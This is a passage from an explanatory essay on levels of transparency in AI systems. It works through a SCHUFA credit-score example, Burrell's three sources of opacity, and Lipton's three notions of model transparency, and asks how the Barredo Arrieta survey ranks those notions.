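# Levels of transparency in AI systems and how classifications differ

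## What transparency means and what a "level" can be

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which someone can know or understand an AI system, or facts about it. Opacity is the lack of transparency, and people often call an opaque system a "black box". The word "transparency" comes from optics, where a transparent material lets light through. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) connects the appeal of transparency to a common metaphor in which knowing is seeing. Because of this metaphor, transparency tends to sound desirable before anyone has settled what people should see, or who should see it. One count found 84 ethics guidelines for AI, and transparency is the most common principle in them.

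Transparency is a popular term, but it has no shared definition. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) collected seven definitions in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*. For example, in work on reproducibility, transparency means disclosing what others need to repeat a result, while in work on interpretability it means an explanation that helps a person understand how a system functions. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition, which is how visible and understandable a system's design, development and deployment are to its stakeholders, the people and organizations with an interest in it. They surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers, and the three groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy. However, respondents chose from a fixed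 list of purposes, so they could agree on what transparency is for and still differ on what counts as transparency.

This ambiguity also affects schemes that sort AI systems into "levels" of transparency. The word "level" is ambiguous too, since it can mean a step on a scale, a part of a system or a type of knowledge, depending on the scheme.

### Models, training and prediction

A model is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into an output. In credit scoring, the inputs are facts about an applicant and the output is a score that indicates how likely the applicant is to repay. The model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine how much each input counts. In neural networks, the type of model behind chatbots, parameters are usually called weights. NTIA's *Glossary*, a US government list of definitions, describes weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's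 output.

The new credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's main private credit bureau, is an example simple enough to work through by hand. SCHUFA launched the score in March 2026. It is the sum of the points for twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the range of points for each criterion. The table below applies these ranges to an invented applicant, Anna, who pays her bills, has used the same bank for over twenty years and moved house three months ago.

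| Criterion | Possible points | Anna's situation | Anna's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Over 20 years | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Old enough for the maximum | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Three months | 0 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | Has none | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None | 117 |
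| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | None | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | Never had one | 9 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Complete | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 840 |

In machine learning, developers set a model's parameters by running a training procedure rather than choosing each one themselves. The procedure uses many past cases with known outcomes, here loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit those cases. The parameters then stay fixed during prediction, when the model computes a score from a new applicant's data.

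SCHUFA names two methods it uses for credit scoring, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. Logistic regression multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds the results, z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where b is a constant. It then converts the sum into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Because the core of the calculation is a sum, developers can rescale the weights into points, and many credit scorecards are made this way. Gradient tree boosting builds a series of decision trees, branching sets of yes-or-no questions, and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The output is also a sum, but it may include hundreds of trees, and a single input such as time at an address can appear in many of them, combined with different inputs each time.

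A model's training can be transparent when its predictions are not, and vice versa. A statistician who knows exactly how boosting works may still not know why a particular applicant got a low score. Anna, by contrast, can add up her points without knowing how SCHUFA arrived at 94 points for living at one address for twenty years.

### Understanding, explanation, disclosure and access

Anna understands how the scorecard works by a fairly demanding standard. Without anyone interpreting the model for her, she can redo the whole calculation with a pencil and see that twenty years at her current address would have given her 934 points.

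Suppose a lender scores Anna with a boosted model of 500 trees instead, and turns her down. The lender can run the model again with altered inputs and report that she would have got the loan after two years at her address. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that is produced afterwards and need not show how the model works. It may be accurate, and Anna can act on it, but it teaches her nothing about the 500 trees. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggests a similar kind of explanation in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its summary of a ruling on an Austrian case in which a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have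 changed the result. Other types of post-hoc explanation deserve more suspicion. Mei and colleagues warn that explanations that do not track cause and effect can help experts find faults in a model, but can also persuade users to trust a system more than they should.

Disclosure means telling people facts about a system, such as who built it, what data went into it and how often it errs. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that useful disclosure is possible even for models that no one can interpret, and that it can cover the characteristics of the training data, the main design choices and the pattern of errors across groups. For example, the lender might report that its model wrongly rejects 8% of reliable payers under thirty and 3% of older ones (these figures are invented). Anna would learn nothing about her own rejection from this,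 though a regulator would learn a good deal. Cofone and Strandburg would treat such a disparity, if strong, as grounds for presuming that the lender must disclose more.

Access means having the code or the weights themselves. An auditor with a copy of the boosted model could run ten thousand invented applicants through it and look for patterns, whereas Anna would just have a file of numbers. The court in the Austrian case said that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Even an expert can learn little from code without weights, because the code determines how the weights combine, while the weights contain what training extracted from the data. Larsson and Heintz similarly doubt that a code review would reveal unfair outcomes, which tend to arise from interactions between algorithms and data.

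People may not understand their score even when the scoring method is published. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analysed complaints from March to May 2026, after SCHUFA had published its points. Complainants still could not tell why their rating had dropped, and some got only general replies when they asked. The federation selected striking cases, so they do not show how common the problem is, and many concerned the switch from the old score to the new one, which the points table does not cover. Some complainants also wanted a justification. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances, but the points table gives only the size of that effect, not the reason for it.

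A transparent score does not make the loan decision transparent, either. Jäger notes that banks may apply their own criteria and look at income and spending. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have moved to the new one, so Anna may be able to follow every step of the new score even though her lender doesn't use it.

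### Three sources of opacity

AI systems can be opaque for different reasons. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine learning computes and how people reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses that the practical purpose of the distinction is to match each form of opacity to the intervention that could prevent harm.

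Secrecy means that an organisation could show outsiders its model, data or methods but chooses not to. The remedy is a duty to disclose. Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or let applicants game the system. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these risks are sometimes real, but argue that companies can also use these claims to hide bias or poor work. They reject the choice between full publication and none, because applicants, competitors and the wider public need different information and would use it differently. The European court took a similar approach, requiring a company that invokes trade secrets to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see.

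Information about an AI system may be fully public and still useless to most people because they lack the skill to interpret it. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes better education in computational thinking, along with independent experts who can advise those affected by automated decisions. The second proposal seems more practical for someone who is about to apply for a loan and has little time to learn.

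Training favours whatever combination of inputs improves the fit, whether or not it means anything to a person. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this "cognitive mismatch". Its cause is high dimensionality, the large number of variables that a model handles at once. A model with 500 inputs has 124,750 possible pairs of inputs, plus all the larger combinations, while a person who wants to know why a loan fell through can keep perhaps a handful of factors in mind. *The Tyranny of Data?* recommends replacing such models with ones that people can interpret, though this may reduce accuracy. If the complex model stays in use, outsiders can still study its effects. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) describes "algorithmic audits", which look for bias in a system's outcomes without necessarily examining its internal workings.

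Fixing one source of opacity does little about the others. If the company published all 500 trees, the model would no longer be secret, but Anna still could not understand it. A statistics course would not give her access to a confidential file, and even a twelve-line model would not help her if the company refused to show it.

The boundary between lack of skill and mismatch is less clear than Burrell's list suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who have the skill to understand a model in principle but cannot do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to check. More education would not help them. Opacity therefore depends on the user as well as the system, so a claim that a model is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies for whom and why.

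### Grades, layers and kinds

The word "level" has three senses in this literature.

A grade is a step on an ordered scale, where a higher step means more transparency. Hotel stars are ordered in the same way, so a four-star hotel ranks above a three-star one even if someone disagrees with the criteria.

A layer is a part of the system or its setting. Layers are not ranked from less to more, and a person can know one thoroughly and another not at all. Smith and colleagues use layers when they divide transparency into upstream matters such as training data, the model itself, and downstream matters such as effects on users and society. For Anna's loan, the layers would include the records that banks send to SCHUFA, the score and the lender's decision.

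A kind is a type of knowledge that is not ranked above or below other types. For example, one person may know a town's street plan and another its history, and neither person's knowledge of the town is a more advanced version of the other's.

We can say "A is more transparent than B" only if levels are grades, because the comparison needs an order. Suppose lender A describes its training data in full but keeps its model secret, while lender B publishes its model but doesn't describe its data. If data count for two points and the model for one, A scores two and B scores one. If the weights are reversed, B scores higher by the same margin. The lenders are the same in both cases, so their ranking depends entirely on the weights, which someone has to justify. Comparisons across kinds of knowledge also depend on weights.

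If lender A discloses everything that lender B does and its training data too, most people would rightly call A more transparent. This is only an apparent exception, because they are ranking the lenders on a scale of their own, from fewer disclosures to more. That scale stops working once B discloses something that A withholds.

Even a proper grade applies only to a particular audience. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers thought that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of end-users. IEEE 7001, a technical standard, sets separate grades for different audiences. It is harder to say whether Zachary Lipton's much-cited definitions of a transparent model form grades at all.

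## Lipton's three notions of a transparent model

In 2016, many machine-learning researchers called their models interpretable, but few explained what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and concluded that the term had no clear meaning, rather than a shared definition that nobody had written down. The paper mainly disputes the popular claim that linear models such as logistic regression, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Lipton had already questioned this claim in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 post on the data-science website KDnuggets. The journal version of the 2016 paper, published in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2018, keeps the definitions almost word for word.

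Lipton first asks why anyone would want more from a model than accurate predictions. One example is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Asthma patients did die less often in the data, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would lose the care that had kept them alive, and testing the model's accuracy on past cases would not reveal this problem.

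Lipton divides the ways of examining a model into transparency, which answers "how does the model work?", and post-hoc interpretability, which answers "what else can the model tell me?" Post-hoc methods include verbal explanations, images that highlight the pixels that most influenced an output, and lists of similar past cases. The two categories overlap, because some post-hoc methods try to work out what individual parameters do. Human decision-makers offer only post-hoc explanations. A loan officer can give reasons for turning Anna down, but nobody can trace the process in the officer's brain, and the reasons may not match it.

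### The three definitions

Lipton distinguishes three notions of transparency:

- **Simulatability:** a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Lipton adds that a person should be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce a prediction.
- **Decomposability:** each part of the model, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation.
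- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning algorithm. For example, they can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets they have not yet seen.

The "algorithm" in algorithmic transparency is the procedure that sets the parameters during training. Later works such as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead use the term for the calculation that turns input data, such as Anna's, into a score.

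Lipton places the three notions at the "level" of the entire model, of its components and of the training algorithm. Here, "level" refers more to where one looks in a system than to how transparent it is. Lipton introduces simulatability as transparency "in the strictest sense" but, unlike *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), does not rank the three notions or say that one contains another. A model can satisfy one notion without satisfying another. If SCHUFA labelled its twelve criteria only V1 to V12, Anna could still add up her points, so the scorecard would be simulatable but not decomposable. A linear model with 10,000 clearly described inputs would be decomposable, but Anna would struggle to simulate it.

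### How many steps a prediction takes

Suppose a person needs five seconds for each multiplication, addition or comparison. A linear model with 10,000 features, or inputs, requires 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 additions, which would take that person about 28 hours without a break.

In a balanced decision tree of depth 20, each prediction follows one path from the top of the tree to a leaf, an end point that holds the prediction. The path involves 20 questions, which take 100 seconds at five seconds each. But the whole tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves and almost as many questions, so reading every question once at the same pace would take about two months.

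Because of cases like this, Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a prediction. The tree needs a thousandth of the linear model's computation but is about 200 times larger. The table compares both with three other models. Two are risk scores for type 2 diabetes, taken from *Shared exposure liability of type 2 diabetes and other chronic conditions*. One adds up 12 weighted facts about a person's exposures and lifestyle, and the other adds up 6,630,149 weighted genetic variants. The third is an invented neural network with five inputs and three hidden units, each of which computes an intermediate sum and passes it on only if it is positive.

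| Model | Size | Operations per prediction | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree of depth 20 | 2,097,151 questions and leaves | 20 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Diabetes score from 12 exposures | 12 weights | 23 | About 2 minutes |
| Small neural network | 22 parameters | 39 | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Linear model with 10,000 features | 10,001 parameters | 20,000 | About 28 hours |
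| Diabetes score from genetic variants | 6,630,149 weights | About 13.3 million | About 2 years |

If it is enough for a person to work out one prediction in reasonable time, the tree is simulatable and the linear model with 10,000 features is not. If a person must contemplate the whole model at once, neither is. Which standard is appropriate depends on the purpose. Anna could check her own rejection by following one path through the tree, but a regulator who wanted to know whether the tree treats any group unfairly would need to examine far more of it.

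Researchers who want a single number for a model's simplicity tend to use its size. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) measures a tree by its number of nodes, a simple regression by its number of features, and a neural network by its number of connections. By that measure, the linear model is much simpler than the tree, even though it takes a thousand times longer to use by hand.

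### What counts as reasonable time

Lipton accepts that "reasonable time" is subjective. An auditor might spend a week on one credit decision, while Anna might give up after ten minutes. But Lipton argues that human cognition is so limited that this ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude.

This reply works for extreme cases. A neural network with a billion weights, each used once per prediction, would take more than 300 years to work through by hand, and no one would call that reasonable. The reply is less helpful in the middle of the range. The tree takes 100 seconds and the linear model takes 100,000, a difference of three orders of magnitude, so by Lipton's estimate people could disagree about whether the linear model takes a reasonable amount of time.

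*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) suggests narrowing the disagreement by separating a model's formal properties, which mathematics or measurement can settle, from choices that depend on the user. For simulatability, the number of operations is a formal property and the time limit is a choice, so two people who disagree about the limit can still agree that the linear model needs 20,000 operations. Counting operations does not show whether people would carry them out correctly, which has to be tested in experiments such as *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019).

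### When the parts make sense

Decomposability requires each part of a model to have a meaning people can understand, but unlike simulatability, it doesn't require that a person be able to work through the whole model. Lipton's examples are a decision tree node that corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" and a weight in a linear model, which people can describe as the strength of association between an input and the outcome.

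The inputs themselves must make sense, so Lipton excludes some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Developers compute engineered features from the raw data. A lender might feed its model the logarithm of Anna's credit limit divided by the average gap between her enquiries. The model gives that quantity a single weight, but it is hard to say what the weight means for Anna. KDnuggets describes the resulting choice as between simple models with uninterpretable features and uninterpretable models with simple features.

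Lipton argues that deep networks have an advantage here because they tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well. This seems only partly right, because Lipton's definition requires intuitive explanations for the inputs, the parameters and the calculations. Raw inputs meet the first condition, but the weights inside a deep network generally have no intuitive explanation.

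Even when every part of a model has a clear explanation, the explanation can mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts the risk of flu from several inputs, including vaccination. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The following invented figures show how.

| | Flu cases among the vaccinated | Flu cases among the unvaccinated |
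|---|---|---|
| Older people | 120 of 800 (15%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people | 6 of 200 (3%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 126 of 1,000 (12.6%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccinated people get flu less often than unvaccinated people in each age group, but more often in the whole population, because most vaccinated people are old and old people are at higher risk. A logistic regression with vaccination as its only input gives vaccination a weight of about +0.62, as if the vaccine caused flu. Adding age as an input changes that weight to about −0.34.

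Finnish data show a similar reversal. Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Spotlight influenza*, followed more than 800,000 people aged 65 to 100 through the 2013/14 flu season. The rate of hospitalisation for respiratory infections was 43% higher among the vaccinated. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, earlier vaccination, past hospital stays and chronic illness, vaccination appeared to reduce the risk by 6%. In the summer of 2013, when flu was barely circulating and the vaccine should have made no difference, vaccinated people still had a 40% higher risk of hospitalisation. Their risk was 8% higher after adjustment, so most of the gap came from who gets vaccinated. The reversal did not occur for laboratory-confirmed flu, where vaccinated people had the lower rate in 2013/14 even before adjustment.

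A modeller cannot assume the distortion always runs in this direction. In *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015), a review of 23 flu vaccine studies, the reviewers judged 17 to be at high risk of distortion because sicker people were more likely to get vaccinated. Five were at high risk of the opposite distortion because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and three of these five were at high risk of both.

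Both weights in the invented example correctly describe the association between vaccination and flu, given the other inputs in each model. But people easily forget that a weight depends on the other inputs, and read it as a fact about the vaccine. Decomposability helps someone understand the model, but learning about the world from it takes further evidence.

### Whether training reaches a unique answer

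Linear models have their clearest advantage in algorithmic transparency. Lipton explains this using the error surface, where each point is a possible setting of the parameters and its height is the model's error on the training data. Training is a search for the lowest point.

Take a linear model with a single weight w that predicts y as wx, and two training cases: x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 3. The squared error is

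(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² = 5w² − 16w + 13.

This is a parabola with one lowest point, at w = 1.6. With more weights the parabola becomes a bowl, and any sensible method of moving downhill reaches the bottom. The bowl doesn't always have a single lowest point. If two inputs always carry the same information, for example, it becomes a valley with many equally low points, but a statistician can check for this before training starts.

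Replacing w with the product of two weights, u and v, is like passing the input through two layers of a very small network. The model can still represent exactly the same predictions, but it no longer has a unique best solution, because every pair with uv = 1.6 is equally good, such as u = 1 and v = 1.6 or u = 2 and v = 0.8. The surface is also flat at u = v = 0, so a procedure that follows the slope will never move if it starts there. Real networks have far more complicated surfaces.

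Lipton wrote that researchers did not understand how deep networks' training procedures worked and could not guarantee in advance that they would work on new problems. The first point still largely holds. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that the field has no unified framework explaining why or how networks learn, and that most training methods were found by trial and error. They are optimistic about a future theory, partly because researchers can record every weight and every training step. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, since the rules of training are fully visible. Visible rules do not satisfy Lipton's notion, which requires people to understand what the rules will lead to.

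The second part now needs a qualification. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that a form of training with added random noise brings a deep network's expected error on its training data down to a known floor. The proof requires smooth, bounded functions inside the network, a suitable amount of noise and very wide layers, whose width must grow at least with the square of the number of training cases. The theorem applies to an idealised continuous process and does not guarantee a unique solution or good predictions on new cases. It gives deep networks some algorithmic transparency, but much less than linear regression has.

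Anna would gain little from this. KDnuggets notes that people outside machine learning who ask for interpretability usually want to understand the model, not the algorithm that produced it. The guarantee matters more to a lender that retrains its model automatically on new data each month.

### Are simple types of model transparent?

Lipton concludes that none of linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees is intrinsically interpretable, because simulatability depends on a model's size and each of these families includes models of any size. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, such as the one in the table above, which takes just over three minutes to work through by hand.

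Decision trees can become hard to read well before they have a million leaves. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) replaces the neural network that controls a simulated grass-seeking creature with a short formula. The creature moves towards the most grass if the amount exceeds its age, measured on a standard scale. The formula matched the network's choice in about 99% of 512 random situations. According to the paper, even a tree with five splits is harder to read than such a formula, because a reader has to trace it path by path. This is the researchers' judgement, not the result of a test on readers.

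A result from computer science seems to contradict Lipton. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. One question is how few of Anna's inputs would have to change to reverse her rejection. For linear models and trees, a computer can answer this efficiently even when the model is large. For neural networks with several layers, the problem is NP-complete, which means no efficient method exists for all cases if, as most computer scientists believe, P ≠ NP. By this measure, linear models and trees are both more interpretable than neural networks, though linear models lose this advantage on a question about counting outcomes. Neither linear models nor trees are more interpretable than the other overall.

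Both results can be true because Barceló and colleagues study how the computation needed for post-hoc explanations grows with size across a whole type of model, while Lipton is concerned with a person who has one particular model to understand. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) also shows that simple models can lose their mathematical advantage, since combining just two linear models can make such explanations intractable to compute.

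Lipton's conclusion matters to regulators and buyers because a rule that requires lenders to use "a linear model" would allow one with 10,000 engineered inputs. A rule that limited the number of inputs and required lenders to explain each one would come closer to requiring simulatability and decomposability.

### Models that outperform people

Lipton saw that requiring transparency could mean giving up accuracy. Some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks. A transparent model might win doctors' trust, for instance, but lead to worse care for patients than a more accurate model would.

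In later discussions of AI safety, this became an objection to simulatability itself. A person who can step through a model in reasonable time can produce its outputs, and so can perform as well as the model, which means that no simulatable model can exceed human ability. A chess program that examines ten million positions before each move may use a method that is easy to describe, but at five seconds a position a person would need more than a year and a half to work out one move, and so could not simulate the program during a game.

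The argument's conclusion is too strong, because a person who follows a rule may do far better than people who don't know it. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, built a score for deciding which defendants to release without bail before trial. It uses only age and the number of missed court dates. A 23-year-old who has missed one court date gets 6 + 6 = 12 points, and a 40-year-old with the same record gets 2 + 6 = 8. The rule releases anyone below 10.5, so only the younger defendant has to post bail.

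Anyone can apply the rule in their head, yet the researchers estimate that it would outperform nearly every judge in their data. It would require bail from half as many defendants, while the share who miss court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. It also does about as well as a random forest that combines 1,000 decision trees and uses 64 inputs. These figures are estimates because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. They also measure only missed court dates. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that judges may have morally relevant information that is unavailable for training an algorithm.

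The objection is stronger for tasks such as chess, where nobody knows a short procedure that plays at the highest level. One possible fix is to drop the time limit and ask only whether a person who had studied the method could carry it out with enough paper. The chess program would then qualify, but so would every neural network whose weights the person could look up. Forbidding people to look up the weights would exclude the networks, but also any decision tree too large to memorise, so the time limit is necessary.

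People can still learn from a model that they cannot simulate. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. All four became better at solving such positions, though none of them could have worked through AlphaZero's calculations by hand.

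## Ranking the three notions as levels

Lipton left simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency unranked. Three years later, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and eleven colleagues put them in order in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications that came out as a preprint in 2019 and in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2020. They treat the notions as nested levels, each of which includes all the lower ones, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. From the bottom up, the levels are:

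- **Algorithmic transparency:** a user can understand the process by which the model produces any output from its input. The model must be fully open to mathematical analysis.
- **Decomposability:** in addition, a person can understand every input, parameter and calculation without extra tools.
- **Simulatability:** in addition, the model is self-contained enough for a person to think and reason about it as a whole.

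A model that reaches none of these levels is opaque and needs post-hoc explanations. Lipton's levels were places to look, whereas these are grades.

### How a decision tree moves down

The survey's main table applies the levels to eleven types of model. Six can be transparent: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, k-nearest neighbours, rule-based learners, generalised additive models and Bayesian models. A particular model's level depends on its size and inputs.

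Suppose Anna's lender uses a decision tree with seven questions, three of them on any one path. She can take in the whole tree, so it is simulatable. The lender then lets the tree grow to a depth of 20, with over a million leaves. Each question is still plain, such as "Has the applicant moved in the past year?", but nobody can take in the whole tree, so it is now only decomposable. Finally, the lender replaces the questions with formulas such as "Is 0.4 times the logarithm of the credit limit, minus 1.3 times the number of enquiries, above 2?" A mathematician can still analyse the tree, but its parts no longer mean much to a reader, so it is now only algorithmically transparent.

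A model drops to the lowest level because of its formulas rather than its size. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) makes this point about trees with a small linear formula at each leaf. Such trees remain decomposable "even if they grow big", provided the inputs are understandable and each question in the tree uses only one of them.

The other types follow a similar pattern. K-nearest neighbours would predict whether Anna will repay by finding the k past applicants most like her and checking whether most of them repaid. With few inputs and a small k, a person can do this by hand. A large k makes that impractical, and a complicated measure of similarity leaves the model with only the lowest level of transparency.

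### The types that reach no level

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rate tree ensembles, support vector machines and three types of neural network as meeting none of the three notions of transparency. (A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.) They also say that combining trees into an ensemble removes every transparent property the single trees had.

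That is plausible for 500 trees. However, the crosses apply to ensembles of any size, while a single tree's level in the table depends on its size. In about 20 seconds, Anna could work through three one-question trees that decide her case by majority vote. Together they seem to meet all three definitions, yet the table gives them no level. A linear support vector machine computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, like a perceptron, which is a neural network with a single unit. The support vector machine's error surface in training is bowl-shaped, with one best set of weights. The survey counts a single perceptron as simulatable but gives support vector machines no level.

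The explainable boosting machine, described by Côté and Côté (2026) in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, belongs in two rows. It is a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input (for example, one for age and another for income), but its curves come from ensembles of shallow boosted trees. It can be transparent if classed as an additive model, but not if classed as a tree ensemble. The additive row seems right, because a reader can look at the finished curves regardless of how many trees produced them.

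Other surveys classify the same model types differently. *Explainable AI* (2021) lists support vector machines as transparent and assigns them all three properties. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) counts random forests, which are ensembles of trees, as inherently interpretable. As Lipton argued about linear models and trees, a family that includes models of very different sizes should not be classified as a whole.

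The table's last column shows whether a model needs post-hoc analysis. It lists "not needed" for all six transparent types and "needed" for the other five, so a buyer gets the same advice about a seven-question tree and a tree that only a mathematician can analyse. The survey's text qualifies this by stating that even logistic regression may need visual explanations for non-experts. It cites a study in which users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when shown probabilities, but in 46% when shown natural frequencies, such as "8 in 100".

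### Two meanings of "algorithmic transparency"

For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm (the training reading). Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as understanding how the model turns an input into an output (the prediction reading). They remark that the term "can be seen in different ways", but do not discuss the change from Lipton's definition.

Their justification still comes from training. They write that a linear model is transparent because users can understand its error surface and so know how the model will act in every situation. A deep network's error surface may be opaque, and training finds only an approximate solution. But the error surface matters only during training and isn't used to compute Anna's score.

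In the one-weight model from the discussion of Lipton, replacing the weight of 1.6 with the product of two weights, 0.8 × 2, changes the error surface but leaves every prediction the same. A user's knowledge of how the model will act therefore cannot come from the shape of the surface.

The justification makes more sense if "every situation" includes retraining on new data, which was Lipton's concern, but on that reading algorithmic transparency is about training after all.

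### Does each level include the ones below it?

The survey states that the levels are nested without arguing for it. An argument would need three premises:

1. Anyone who can simulate a model can work through all of its calculations.
2. Anyone who can work through all of a model's calculations understands each of its parts.
3. Anyone who understands each part of a model understands its algorithm.

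It would follow that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. The first premise is true on Lipton's definition of simulatability, but the other two are doubtful.

A perceptron with three anonymous inputs, V1, V2 and V3, might approve a loan if 2V1 − 3V2 + 4V3 − 6 is above zero. For an applicant with the values 5, 2 and 1, the result is 10 − 6 + 4 − 6 = 2, so it approves the loan. The calculation takes three multiplications, three additions or subtractions and one comparison, or 35 seconds at five seconds per operation. A person can do it without knowing what the inputs mean. The perceptron is therefore simulatable in Lipton's sense, but it is not decomposable, because the survey requires every input of a decomposable model to be readily interpretable.

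The best reply is that the survey uses a stronger definition of simulatability, which requires that a person be able to think and reason about the model. In the table, a simulatable linear model must have human-readable inputs. Someone who doubles V1 without knowing what it stands for is doing arithmetic without reasoning about lending.

This reply keeps the nesting by making decomposability part of the definition of simulatability. Counting operations is then no longer enough to determine whether a model is simulatable. The reply also leaves no name for the useful property that would let an auditor with the formula and Anna's three values confirm that the lender had calculated her result correctly, even if the lender kept the meaning of the inputs secret.

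Under the training reading, understanding a model's parts does not imply understanding its algorithm. Suppose a tiny network makes a prediction in three operations. It multiplies an input x by a weight u, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies what remains by a second weight v. Suppose also that training uses the same two cases as before (x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 3) and starts at u = −1 and v = 1. The network then outputs zero for both cases, and its squared error is 2² + 3² = 13. Slightly changing either weight leaves both outputs at zero, so a training procedure that follows the slope of the error never changes the weights. With u = 1 and v = 1.6, the error would be only 0.2. A person can understand this network completely even though its training is not guaranteed to reach a good solution.

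Ordinary decision trees have a similar problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* explains that standard training picks the best-looking question at each step, which can produce trees that are larger or less accurate than necessary. Newer methods search for a provably optimal small tree, but the same study found that methods which optimise for compactness or flexibility can take up to a hundred times as long to train as simpler ones. Limiting the number of inputs a model uses can also make training harder. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that building this limit into training leads to problems that are NP-hard and non-convex, meaning that the error surface is no longer a simple bowl.

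Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can answer with the prediction reading, in which algorithmic transparency means understanding how an input becomes an output. Someone who has worked through the tiny network understands this even if its training went badly, so the premise is hard to deny on this reading.

However, the prediction reading makes the lowest level too easy to reach. A deep network also turns inputs into outputs by a known procedure: multiply, add, apply a fixed function and pass the result on. If knowing the procedure is enough, deep networks are algorithmically transparent. Requiring users to also understand why these particular numbers lead to this output would exclude deep networks, but it would also exclude the huge tree with formulas for questions, which the survey places on the lowest level. The survey excludes networks because of their error surface, and so relies on the training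 reading that it has given up. The prediction reading also gives a lender no term for whether its monthly retraining will work.

Given both replies, the levels are nested, but only because of how the terms are defined. A more modest claim holds for actual models. As a decision tree with plain questions grows, people become unable to simulate it long before its parts stop making sense.

### How later surveys changed the order

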